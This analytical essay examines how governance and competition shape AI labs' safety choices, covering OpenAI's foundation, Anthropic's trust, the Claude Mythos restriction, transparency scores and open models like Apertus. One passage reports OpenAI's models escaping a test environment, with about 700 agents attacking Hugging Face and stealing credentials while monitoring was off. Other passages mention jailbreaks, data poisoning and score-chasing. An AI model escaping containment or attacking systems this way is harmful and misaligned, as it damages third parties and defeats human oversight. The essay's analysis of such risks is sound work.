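In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to separate the business from the nonprofit altogether. The business would become a typical public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit would concentrate on philanthropy. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities there, were already reviewing OpenAI's plans. In Delaware the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in this case are all of humanity, as Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains. Under pressure from both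 offices, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. The final arrangement has five main parts:

1. The business became a public benefit corporation, and OpenAI removed the caps on investors' returns.
2. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake.
3. A special class of shares gives the foundation the sole power to appoint the company's directors, as well as the power to remove them.
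4. On safety and security, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
5. The Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the foundation's board, can require changes to a model or halt its release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.

OpenAI set out most of these terms in a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025). The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but cannot be a director. The foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, and the company must report publicly on its mission every year. A California court will decide any dispute between the two sides about the terms.

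These terms partly answer McDonnell and Rozenshtein's worry that nobody can hold a nonprofit board to account, and they go further than ordinary benefit corporation law. However, the foundation's board can give up its special shares, and most of its members also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for such directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." In September 2026 Paul Christiano joined Kolter as a second director who serves only on the foundation's board.

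The foundation also gave up a claim to future profits. Under the old caps, the nonprofit would have received most of the money if OpenAI had become extraordinarily profitable. It now receives 26%, though it can start spending sooner. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors the agreements, values the stake at nearly $200 billion but still calls the restructuring a major loss for the public.

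OpenAI has changed the wording of its mission too. Its earlier tax filings described AI that "safely benefits humanity" and work free of any need for a financial return. The filing for 2024 left out both and gave the mission only as ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. OpenAI says the mission has not changed, and its lawyers repeated this at the trial. The omission probably has little legal effect, because the memorandum relies on the wording in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, not on its tax forms. Still, a donor or regulator who read only the 2024 filing would find no promise about safety.

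### How the safety committee has used its powers

Kolter testified at the trial that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and had caused other delays by requesting more information. He said nobody at the company had resisted. His testimony is the best evidence that the foundation's power is real. But OpenAI has not explained which models the committee delayed, for how long or why, so outsiders cannot tell whether the delays hurt the company much.

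The campaign Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee can do its job. The committee's members work part-time, and there is no public sign that it has its own staff. The campaign also objects to testimony by Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company "ensures safety". Taylor was answering a question about whether the nonprofit employed safety researchers, so the remark reveals less than it seems to out of context.

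A more serious challenge came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment. About 700 AI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and stole some of its internal credentials. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible. On 27 June its staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and OpenAI resumed the tests three days later. It had not switched on the system that monitors models' reasoning for signs of trouble.

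The committee's power to halt a release did not help here, because the models had not been released. The committee also oversees safety during development, but OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone told it about the earlier warnings. After the incident, OpenAI slowed some of its training and promised new safeguards.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued in 2024, alleging that Altman, Brockman and OpenAI had "stolen a charity". He asked the court to order more than $100 billion returned to the nonprofit, remove Altman and Brockman, and undo the restructuring. The Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* reports that on 18 May 2026 a jury of nine unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The jury's role was advisory, but the judge accepted its finding and dismissed the claims. Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had broken its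 charitable commitments. OpenAI's lawyers had denied that Musk donated on the condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit.

Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. His company xAI filed the appeal that was reported in July, in a separate dispute with OpenAI over trade secrets.

Musk's case suggests that donors cannot easily enforce a charity's purpose. He was rich enough to pay for a three-week trial and still lost because he missed a deadline. Without going to trial, the attorneys general forced OpenAI to keep the nonprofit in control. They also have a clearer claim to represent the public than Musk, who owned a competitor.

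### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written most of OpenAI's charter. Amazon and Google invested heavily in the company. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, worried investors and customers asked Anthropic's general counsel whether the same thing could happen there, and were told it could not. That probably reassured investors, but it should concern anyone who wants an independent body to be able to overrule the management.

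At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust might limit investors' power. It is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company, who vote as a unit through one special share that pays nothing and that they cannot sell. By October 2026 there were four trustees, including the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs, according to UA.News' *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust*. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi writes that the trust looks suited to overseeing a company but not to judging AI safety.

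According to *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), the trust elects three of Anthropic's seven directors outright and nominates a fourth, but it can neither appoint nor remove the fourth without the consent of a board committee that the founders are expected to control. News reports usually describe this arrangement as the trust appointing four directors. If the trust and the founders were in conflict, each could count on three seats, and the deciding seat would go to somebody acceptable to both.

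Shareholders elect the other three directors, but the founders control that vote too, because a company they own together, Founder LLC, holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters. The prospectus for Anthropic's share sale describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

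The founders can even dissolve the trust if all seven agree and a majority of voting shareholders support them, as NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) explains. Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, told NPR that if the trust wanted to delay a powerful model for a few months of tests, the founders and employees could together remove its power. The threat alone might make the trustees back down.

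Anthropic's design therefore protects the founders from investors better than it protects the public from the founders. That may work well while the founders care about safety, but it gives the public little protection if they change their minds or sincerely misjudge how dangerous a model is. The trust should gain influence once most of the founders have left.

### Who can stop a release, and what would it cost them?

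| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who normally decides on a release | The chief executive or a substitute, after advice from an internal safety group | The prospectus does not make this clear |
| Who can stop it from outside the management | The foundation's safety committee, directly | The trust, but only by replacing directors |
| Financial stake of the body with that power | The foundation owns 26% of the company | None |
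| Who can take the power away | The foundation's own board, after notifying the attorney general | All seven founders together with a majority of voting shareholders |

OpenAI has the stronger formal check. Its committee can order a halt to a release, whereas Anthropic's trustees would have to remove directors, find replacements and hope that the new board overruled the management, and they might not do this in time. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's board has its own safety and risk committee, but the committee's members are directors of the company.

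On the other hand, Anthropic's trustees lose nothing when they say no. The founders' stakes were each worth more than $20 billion after the November 2026 listing, and employees together held about $232 billion. If a long delay reduced Anthropic's share price by a hypothetical 5%, each founder would lose more than $1 billion on paper and the employees about $12 billion. The founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which makes greed a less likely motive, but a founder may also want as much money as possible for a good cause.

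OpenAI's foundation has the same difficulty. A 5% fall in OpenAI's value would cost the foundation about $10 billion, ten times the minimum it planned in March 2026 to spend over the following year. A director might believe that losing the grants would do more harm than releasing the model. The memorandum rules out this argument because it tells directors to ignore shareholders' financial interests, and the foundation is a shareholder. But OpenAI has not published its definition of a safety decision, and managers could present a hurried launch as an ordinary business matter.

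Both companies have enough money to survive a brief delay. Anthropic had about $131 billion in hand before its listing, by thezvi's reading of the prospectus. It had also committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing, so it needs its revenue to keep growing. The company might find it easy to wait two months for more tests but very hard to stop developing stronger models for two years.

### Selling shares to the public

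Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company raised $81.3 billion from the public offering and another $26 billion from a private sale. Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe, and said the money strengthened its resolve. This makes some sense, because a company with plenty of cash can better afford to lose sales. But shareholders can now see within minutes how much an unpopular safety decision has lowered the share price.

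In June, OpenAI filed confidential papers for a stock market listing. *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) reports that in September Altman ruled out listing in 2026, saying that concerns about AI safety made it an "ill-advised moment". If that was the reason, OpenAI delayed raising a great deal of money for the sake of safety. *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026* (Stan, 2026) is more sceptical. Reports in June had already mentioned a listing in 2027, and said that Altman was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion. Safety may well have been one of the reasons, but the decision is weak evidence that OpenAI will accept a financial loss for it.

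Staying private isn't obviously safer. Listed companies must publish more about their finances and risks than private ones, and the law professor Stavros Gadinis told Ortutay that this transparency could restrain Anthropic as effectively as its special structure. Outsiders know much less about how OpenAI's foundation supervises the company, because the law requires the foundation to disclose little.

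Critics say that the market has captured both companies. The New York Times concluded after Altman's return in 2023 that "AI belongs to the capitalists now". Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company*, argues that a listed Anthropic will have to put its shareholders first. This misdescribes its legal structure, because those shareholders cannot elect a majority of the board. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) makes nearly the opposite complaint, that public investors will have no say in how the founders run the company.

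The critics have a better case if capture means pressure from staff, suppliers and rivals. OpenAI's investors had no votes in 2023 but still helped to reverse the board's decision. According to a list of criticisms in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a post on the blog thezvi, Anthropic has dropped its earlier commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. Amodei replied with a list of decisions that cost the company money, such as delaying Claude Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China. The post acknowledges that these costs were substantial. Anthropic therefore sometimes gives up revenue for safety, but it is no longer willing to commit to falling behind its rivals for that reason.

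Evidence from other industries is mildly encouraging. Charitable foundations control many companies in Denmark, and McDonnell and Rozenshtein report that these companies generally perform about as well as ordinary firms, often with less risk and more stability. There is less research on whether they do more good or less harm, though what exists is fairly positive. However, probably few of these companies have faced competition as expensive as that in AI.

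Even if Anthropic or OpenAI held back, a less cautious competitor could still cause the disaster they were trying to prevent. McDonnell and Rozenshtein suggest that governments could favour companies with strong governance, or even let only such companies develop AI, and could appoint one or two directors themselves. They also warn that regulators might relax if a company's structure looks impressive. The rules would have to bind the rest of the industry too, because thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company would mostly wait to slow down until its competitors agreed to do the same.

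## Claude Mythos, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 4: release and disclosure under competition

A company's releases are better evidence than its legal structure of how much it will give up for safety. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its most capable model from the public because the model was so good at attacking software. A year earlier, Google and Meta had each launched a leading model without the usual account of how they had built and tested it.

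### Why Anthropic held back Claude Mythos

Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it warned that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. A general release would have given criminals that ability before software makers had time to fix their products. Anthropic therefore offered the model only to members of a programme for finding and fixing such flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic invited about 150 more in June. Members used the model over the internet and never received its weights.

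By restricting the model, Anthropic gave up sales to everyone else, and it also provided up to $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations. It still earned some money from members who used up their credits, charging them $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $125 per million of output. In October Amodei wrote that holding the model back from February to June had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post. Outsiders can't check this estimate or tell whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve everyone in April. If it didn't, it gave up less by restricting the model than it seems.

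The announcement was also good publicity. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compares it to OpenAI's promotion of GPT-2 in 2019, when OpenAI first withheld the model as too dangerous and then released it in stages. Glasswing's members included two of Anthropic's main investors, Amazon and Google, and many companies that might become large customers. Caution may therefore have been in Anthropic's commercial interest, though that doesn't mean it was insincere. But if Anthropic had exaggerated the danger, the exercise would look much more like marketing.

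Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) tried to answer its title question by assessing two skills separately, finding a flaw and exploiting it. For exploitation, Epoch combined about fifteen standard tests into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had thought the two models were equally good, partly because they had looked at results from an early version of Mythos.

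The evidence about finding flaws is weaker. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 well-known organisations in May was 262% above the 2025 level, but Glasswing had brought a surge of spending on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. In curl, a heavily checked open-source program, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI still concludes that the danger was more than hype, because wide access would probably have forced software makers to repair flaws much faster. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, tested the model directly. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement in simulated attacks with several steps.

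On 9 June Anthropic put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale, although a US government order took it off the market for most of that month. Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model. It is hard to judge whether two months gave defenders enough time, because the number of recorded flaws was still rising in May. Even so, Anthropic restricted its best product while a strong competitor was on sale, and Epoch AI's evidence suggests it had a real reason to.

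### Late and missing documents

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and within days let people use it for free. It did not publish a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its test results, until 16 April. Google had promised the White House in 2023 that it would publish safety reports on important new models, and it made a similar promise at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. Google said that the release was experimental and that it had already tested the model, but the experimental label did little to limit who could use it. Outside researchers complained that the model card gave few details about tests for dangerous capabilities. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused Google of breaking the Seoul promise, which Google denied.

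Meta released two Llama 4 models on 5 April 2025, with downloadable weights, a model card and a blog post. The year before, it had published a technical report of about 90 pages on the training and testing of Llama 3, but it published no such report for Llama 4. Meta had also entered a different version, tuned for conversation, in a popular public ranking of chatbots, so people could learn little from the result about the models they could download.

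Neither case shows that a company skipped its tests. Google could have withdrawn Gemini 2.5 if the late model card had revealed a problem, whereas Meta could not recall weights that people had already downloaded. Anybody with the weights could run their own tests, though.

Competition is a plausible cause of the lack of detailed reports when Gemini 2.5 and Llama 4 were released. The two launches came within two weeks of each other, and a detailed report takes time to write and may help rivals. Another likely cause is that breaking a voluntary promise carried no penalty. Competition can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic published full test results for Mythos Preview, a model that most people couldn't use.

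### Promises that depend on rivals

Some labs' safety policies allow for the possibility that competitors will be less careful. Google wrote in its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 that its adoption of the protocols may depend on whether organizations "across the field adopt similar protocols". OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Anthropic's policy of October 2024 contained a similar exception in a footnote.

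A reasonable argument for these clauses is that if a rival has already released an equally dangerous model, a lab that holds its own back loses customers and protects hardly anyone. In the two-lab example based on Armstrong and colleagues' model, a lab with moderate enmity does best by copying its rival, which is the policy the clauses set out. OpenAI also attached conditions that it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's.

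Each lab decides for itself whether a rival has been careless enough to trigger the exception. If several labs have such an exception, one reckless competitor could lower the standard for all of them.

### Thirteen companies and 100 indicators

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measured how much 13 AI companies disclose. Companies earned one point for each of 100 indicators on which they disclosed enough. Of these indicators, 34 cover the data, labour and computing used to build a model, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover its distribution and use.

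| Companies | Average score |
|---|---|
| IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

IBM scored 95, the highest in the history of the index, and disclosed six things that no other company did. Midjourney and xAI scored 14. The companies were most secretive about their training data, the computing they used for training, how people use their models, and what effects the models have. Most published test results, but often with too little detail for anyone to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, and a model may do well on questions because it has already seen them. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for basic information about their models, such as size and design.

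The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025. Some of this fall comes from changes in the index. For 2025, Wan and colleagues rewrote the indicators and made several harder to satisfy. They also added four companies, which averaged 21.5. Without them the average would have been about 49. The 2025 average is close to the 37 of the first edition in 2023, but that edition used only information that was already public, while in 2024 companies submitted reports and could reveal new facts in them.

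Companies became less open in some respects. According to Stanford CRFM's summary of its own project, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), only 30% of the companies the centre contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. Meta's score on the index halved. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

Markets do not always favour secrecy. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to other businesses, and the four companies that do so earned about five times as many points on average as the rest on data, labour and computing. This fits Askell and colleagues' argument that markets can reward what buyers can check. A bank's lawyers may ask where a model's training data came from because the bank could be sued over it, while few people using a chatbot at home would think to ask.

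Four companies is a small sample, though, and the fourth, Amazon, is only in the middle group. None of the top three competes at the frontier, so they probably have fewer secrets worth protecting. Anthropic and OpenAI also sell a great deal to businesses, which evidently don't demand IBM's level of disclosure. Wan and colleagues think the differences mostly reflect how much each company cares about transparency, and they do not expect market forces to make companies disclose more in the most secretive areas. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, all finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid a very low score but see little to gain from a very high one.

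Whether a lab releases its model weights is a poor guide to how open it is about other things. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba let people download their models but scored only 30 on average.

The 2025 index covers only companies, so it cannot show whether public or charitable developers disclose more. Two collaborative projects did well in earlier editions. In 2023 Hugging Face's entry, based on BLOOMZ, a model that grew out of a volunteer project, scored 53, one point behind the leader, Meta. In 2024 the BigCode collaboration came first with 85 for StarCoder, a model that writes code. But two companies, Hugging Face and ServiceNow, led BigCode, and IBM has since scored higher on harder indicators, so companies can evidently be very open if they want to be.

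### The labs ask for limits

In September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for companies to slow the improvement of their models. He argued that AI was increasingly speeding up its own development and that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models showed what could go wrong. He admitted that commercial incentives could make the risks worse. He proposed that each lab give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that labs in democratic countries agree on standards and limits, and that governments then seek agreement with countries such as China. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for others. Altman soon promised that OpenAI would admit them too, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

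That exchange is some evidence for what Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a "Race to the Top". Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in those practices. Competition for staff could well have this effect, since the threat of losing researchers helped to reverse Altman's dismissal in 2023. But Amodei concedes that the method works best for a company in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a company could set an example from second place.

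In September Anthropic also disclosed that safety work took 6% of the computing it used for AI research and development in one week of July 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). Safety research may need less computing than training does, so 6% is not necessarily too little, but outsiders can compare later figures with it.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from improving models to safety and security work. Smaller research runs continued. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original timetable, and that the company had told investors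 in October about a delay of more than a month. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the day of the announcement, although index funds also had to buy them at the time.

A few hours later OpenAI published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Labs would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already suggested a way to measure capability, using a model's *loss* after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the correct i-th piece of a text with N pieces, then

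L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ

is its loss, and e^L is its *perplexity*. A model that gave every correct piece a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4. Better models have lower values.

According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Pachocki also published OpenAI's figures and acknowledged that they would help competitors see where the company stood. Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), publishing Anthropic's figures and offering to work on shared measures. Labs rarely disclose such information. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this kind of openness about progress can make a race more dangerous.

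But Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, did not accept pretraining loss as a sufficient basis for limits. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives figures for OpenAI's models which show that later training can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. The figures measure capability with Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
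|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan also warned that labs could manipulate the measure, and that they might respond to a limit on pretraining by doing more reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to chase scores in unwanted ways. He would add tests of finished models, checks on whether they can evade monitoring, outside auditors, and a waiting period before a lab uses a new model to build the next one. His objections are sound, but each company also has a commercial interest in which measure the industry adopts, because a limit on loss would first restrict the lab that was ahead in pretraining.

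So far the labs have coordinated on steps that require little sacrifice, such as admitting evaluators and exchanging data, but have not agreed on a limit that would force one of them to stop. The law is part of the reason. Amodei notes that some kinds of coordination would be legally difficult without government support, and Pachocki proposes that each lab adopt the limits individually, which may be safer under antitrust law than a joint agreement. Governments have offered limited help. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown and Xi Jinping dismissed Amodei's plan as a Cold War tactic, although the White House has since taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

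Amodei concludes that only legislation can make every company comply. He wants Congress to require labs to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to develop its successor, but for now Anthropic has promised to wait only 14 days. The difference suggests that competition limits what one company will do alone. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow, and questions whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. A general slowdown might help the leader keep its lead, but a law written and enforced by others would raise less suspicion of that motive than an agreement among the labs.

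Amodei has promised to extend the training delay if security is not good enough by January. If Anthropic extends it while OpenAI carries on, and the outside evaluators can confirm it, that will be better evidence of restraint than a six-week delay that nobody else could check.

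## Apertus and OLMo: open models from public universities and a charity

Some developers without investors publish almost everything about their models. In September 2025 two Swiss public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released Apertus, a family of language models trained with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American nonprofit, makes a similar family called OLMo. Both are fully open, so anyone can download the training data and code as well as the weights. Neither is near the frontier, and Ai2's experience in 2026 suggests that a charity will find it hard to get there.

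### What went into Apertus

The larger Apertus model has 70 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), and the smaller has 8 billion. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report in *Apertus* that the larger model's main training run took about 6 million hours of chip time and 6.74 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb, six operations per parameter for each token of training text, gives nearly the same figure: 6 × 70 billion parameters × 15 trillion tokens = 6.3 × 10²⁴. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk", so Apertus falls below the threshold.

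The team trained Apertus only on openly available data and took unusual care over consent. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask AI companies not to crawl their sites. Developers who respect the file usually check it only when they collect a page. In January 2025, the Apertus team checked the files of the largest sites and removed all text from those that by then disallowed AI crawlers, even pages collected as early as 2013. This removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the text in other languages. If a site had no such file, the team assumed it could use the text.

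Its protection of personal data is more limited. The filters replace email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with markers, but not names.

The team also tried to stop the model from reciting its training text. During training, a rule based on the previous 50 tokens selects some tokens for the model to skip, meaning it does not learn to predict them. The rule skips the same tokens every time a passage appears, so the model never learns the whole passage. To test this, the team planted extracts from old books in the training data, some of them 128 times, and found that the model recited them no better than books it had never seen. The method failed on famous texts such as the Bible and the US Constitution. These appear online in many slightly different layouts, and even an extra line break can change which tokens are skipped, so the model can learn from one copy the tokens it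 skipped in another.

Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which has adapted Apertus for Southeast Asian languages, says that a truly open developer has to give up some data and therefore some performance. The Swiss universities accepted this loss of performance, which a company selling the model might not have done. But they left out data mainly to respect copyright and privacy, and leaving it out does little to prevent a catastrophe.

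### The charter and the safety tests

The principles that guide Apertus are public. The Swiss AI Charter has 11 articles, one of which forbids the model to seek power or try to preserve itself. The team surveyed 163 Swiss residents about the articles. Among those who gave an opinion, agreement averaged 97%. For the article on preventing harm, 91% of all answers were that a chatbot should "always" follow it. The survey is weak evidence that people would approve of what the model does in a hard case, because principles this general are easy to agree with.

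To train Apertus on controversial questions, the team had another model, Qwen3-32B, score possible answers from 1 to 9 for how well they followed the charter. Outsiders can read the charter and the scoring instructions, but they can't fully check Qwen3-32B because its developer, the Chinese company Alibaba, has not published its training data.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues compared Apertus with other models on knowledge and safety. The last two columns come from HarmBench, a set of requests for help with things like cybercrime and chemical weapons.

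| Model | General knowledge, English | General knowledge, many languages | Harmful answers to plain requests | Harmful answers when the user tries known tricks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | 69.6% | 62.7% | 10.3% | 36.2% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 77.9% | 61.3% | 9.7% | 25.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 87.5% | 77.8% | 24.7% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B (Alibaba) | 86.6% | 77.7% | 13.1% | 10.1% |

The two fully open models refused plain requests more often than the companies' models did, but Alibaba's model was by far the best at resisting tricks. Four models are too few to show whether ownership has an effect, and the differences probably depend more on how each developer trained its model to refuse.

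The Apertus team did not try to make its model resist jailbreaks. Anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to remove its refusals, so the team left that protection to whoever runs it. The team also wanted many people to adopt the model and worried that too much emphasis on safety would make it less useful. Public universities have no revenue to lose, but they still want users, and a company might have made the same tradeoff for the same reason.

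The training data covered 1,811 languages, but the main multilingual safety test covered only 12. This leaves a gap because a request that a model refuses in English may succeed in translation. The team also tested some dangers by hand, including weapons, false medical claims and propaganda in rarely supported languages. It found room for improvement but nothing it thought justified a delay.

### Version 1.5 and its users

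The universities released the weights of Apertus 1.5 on 14 July 2026. The new version can understand images and audio and reason at length before answering. Its technical report, *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), did not appear until October. By comparison, Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was about three weeks late. Public institutions committed to openness can also be late with documentation, although outsiders could at least run their own tests on the Apertus weights.

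The summary of training data that European law requires was online within days. AIAL, an Irish research group, scored the summary in August. Its *Apertus v1.5* (2026) gives the summary 87 out of 100 for transparency, but only 48 for the clarity of its general information.

By September people had downloaded Apertus more than four million times, according to *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026). Downloads are a poor measure of use, and the project's community lead knew of about 70 deployments by outside organisations. The canton of Ticino has chosen Apertus to translate administrative documents, and its migration office handles personal papers in several languages. Being able to download the weights makes this work safer for Ticino. EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) explains that the canton runs the service itself, so it does not have to send sensitive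 documents to a commercial provider.

Soon after Apertus launched in 2025, some users called it "unusable". Liip, a digital agency in Zurich, tried it in a tool that answers residents' questions about the city. Liip found version 1.5 more useful and more likely to respond that it had no answer, but still worse than commercial models at sticking to its sources. The agency has not yet used Apertus for clients. In the Apertus team's own tests, the 70-billion-parameter model scored well below similar open-weight models in programming, mathematics and reasoning.

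Some of the weakness came from haste. Hernández-Cano and colleagues suspect that they set the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each training step, too low for the larger model. They say their tight schedule left no time to work out the right value. The schedule affected quality more than safety here, but it shows that a project without investors can still be rushed.

### What outsiders can check

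Outsiders can test how an ordinary open-weight model behaves, but they can only guess why it behaves that way. Ai2 releases OLMo's training data and code as well as its weights, along with checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training. If OLMo does well on a test, researchers can search the training data for the test questions. None of the 13 companies in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index adequately disclosed this overlap between training and test data. If OLMo behaves badly, researchers can use the checkpoints to find when the behaviour began, then retrain the model from just before that point with different data.

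According to Ai2, other researchers have used these materials to find unintended behaviour, gaps in medical knowledge and reuse of human-written text. Few claims about AI training have been checked by repeating the whole training run, but Google has done this for Olmo 3 7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on its own chips, according to Ai2 (2026).

Apertus allows similar work on a larger model. Its training data include a small number of examples planted for research on *data poisoning*, in which an attacker adds text to the training data to change how a model behaves. A company would have little reason to plant such examples in its own product, and its customers might object.

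The most worrying behaviour may appear only in models much stronger than OLMo, so finding none in OLMo is very weak evidence that Claude or GPT-6 is safe. Methods that work on OLMo might still help a commercial lab examine its own systems.

### Ai2 loses its leaders

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen started Ai2 in 2014 and funded it until his death, when his estate took over the funding. Its main backer is now the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation created on Allen's instructions. The Decoder's *Microsoft hires top AI researchers from Allen Institute for AI* reports that the fund prefers applied projects to expensive research on frontier models. The fund is also replacing annual funding with grants for specific proposals.

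In March 2026 Microsoft hired Ali Farhadi, Ai2's former chief executive, along with the senior researchers Hanna Hajishirzi and Ranjay Krishna. Hajishirzi had led OLMo and a $152 million project with the chip maker Nvidia and the US government's National Science Foundation. All three kept their university posts but joined the Microsoft team that is trying to build superintelligence. The chair of Ai2's board cited the cost of competing with companies on the largest models.

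Ai2's capabilities changed without a takeover. The fund's new priorities gave people who wanted to build large models a reason to leave, and a company that could pay for such models was hiring. OpenAI's board learned in 2023 how much an organisation depends on staff who can go elsewhere. A nonprofit is more exposed to departures because it cannot offer shares that researchers would forfeit by leaving.

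Ai2 still trains models from scratch. In October it said that the next Olmo was in pretraining and would use only part of the model for each token to save computation. It did not give the model's size in the announcement. On 30 November Ai2 released Olmicro, a set of five models ranging from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, with checkpoints, code and logs. Universities can afford to study models of this size, which are plainly meant for research. Ai2 therefore still does the work that makes it useful to safety researchers, but it is not yet clear whether it can afford to do so at a large scale.

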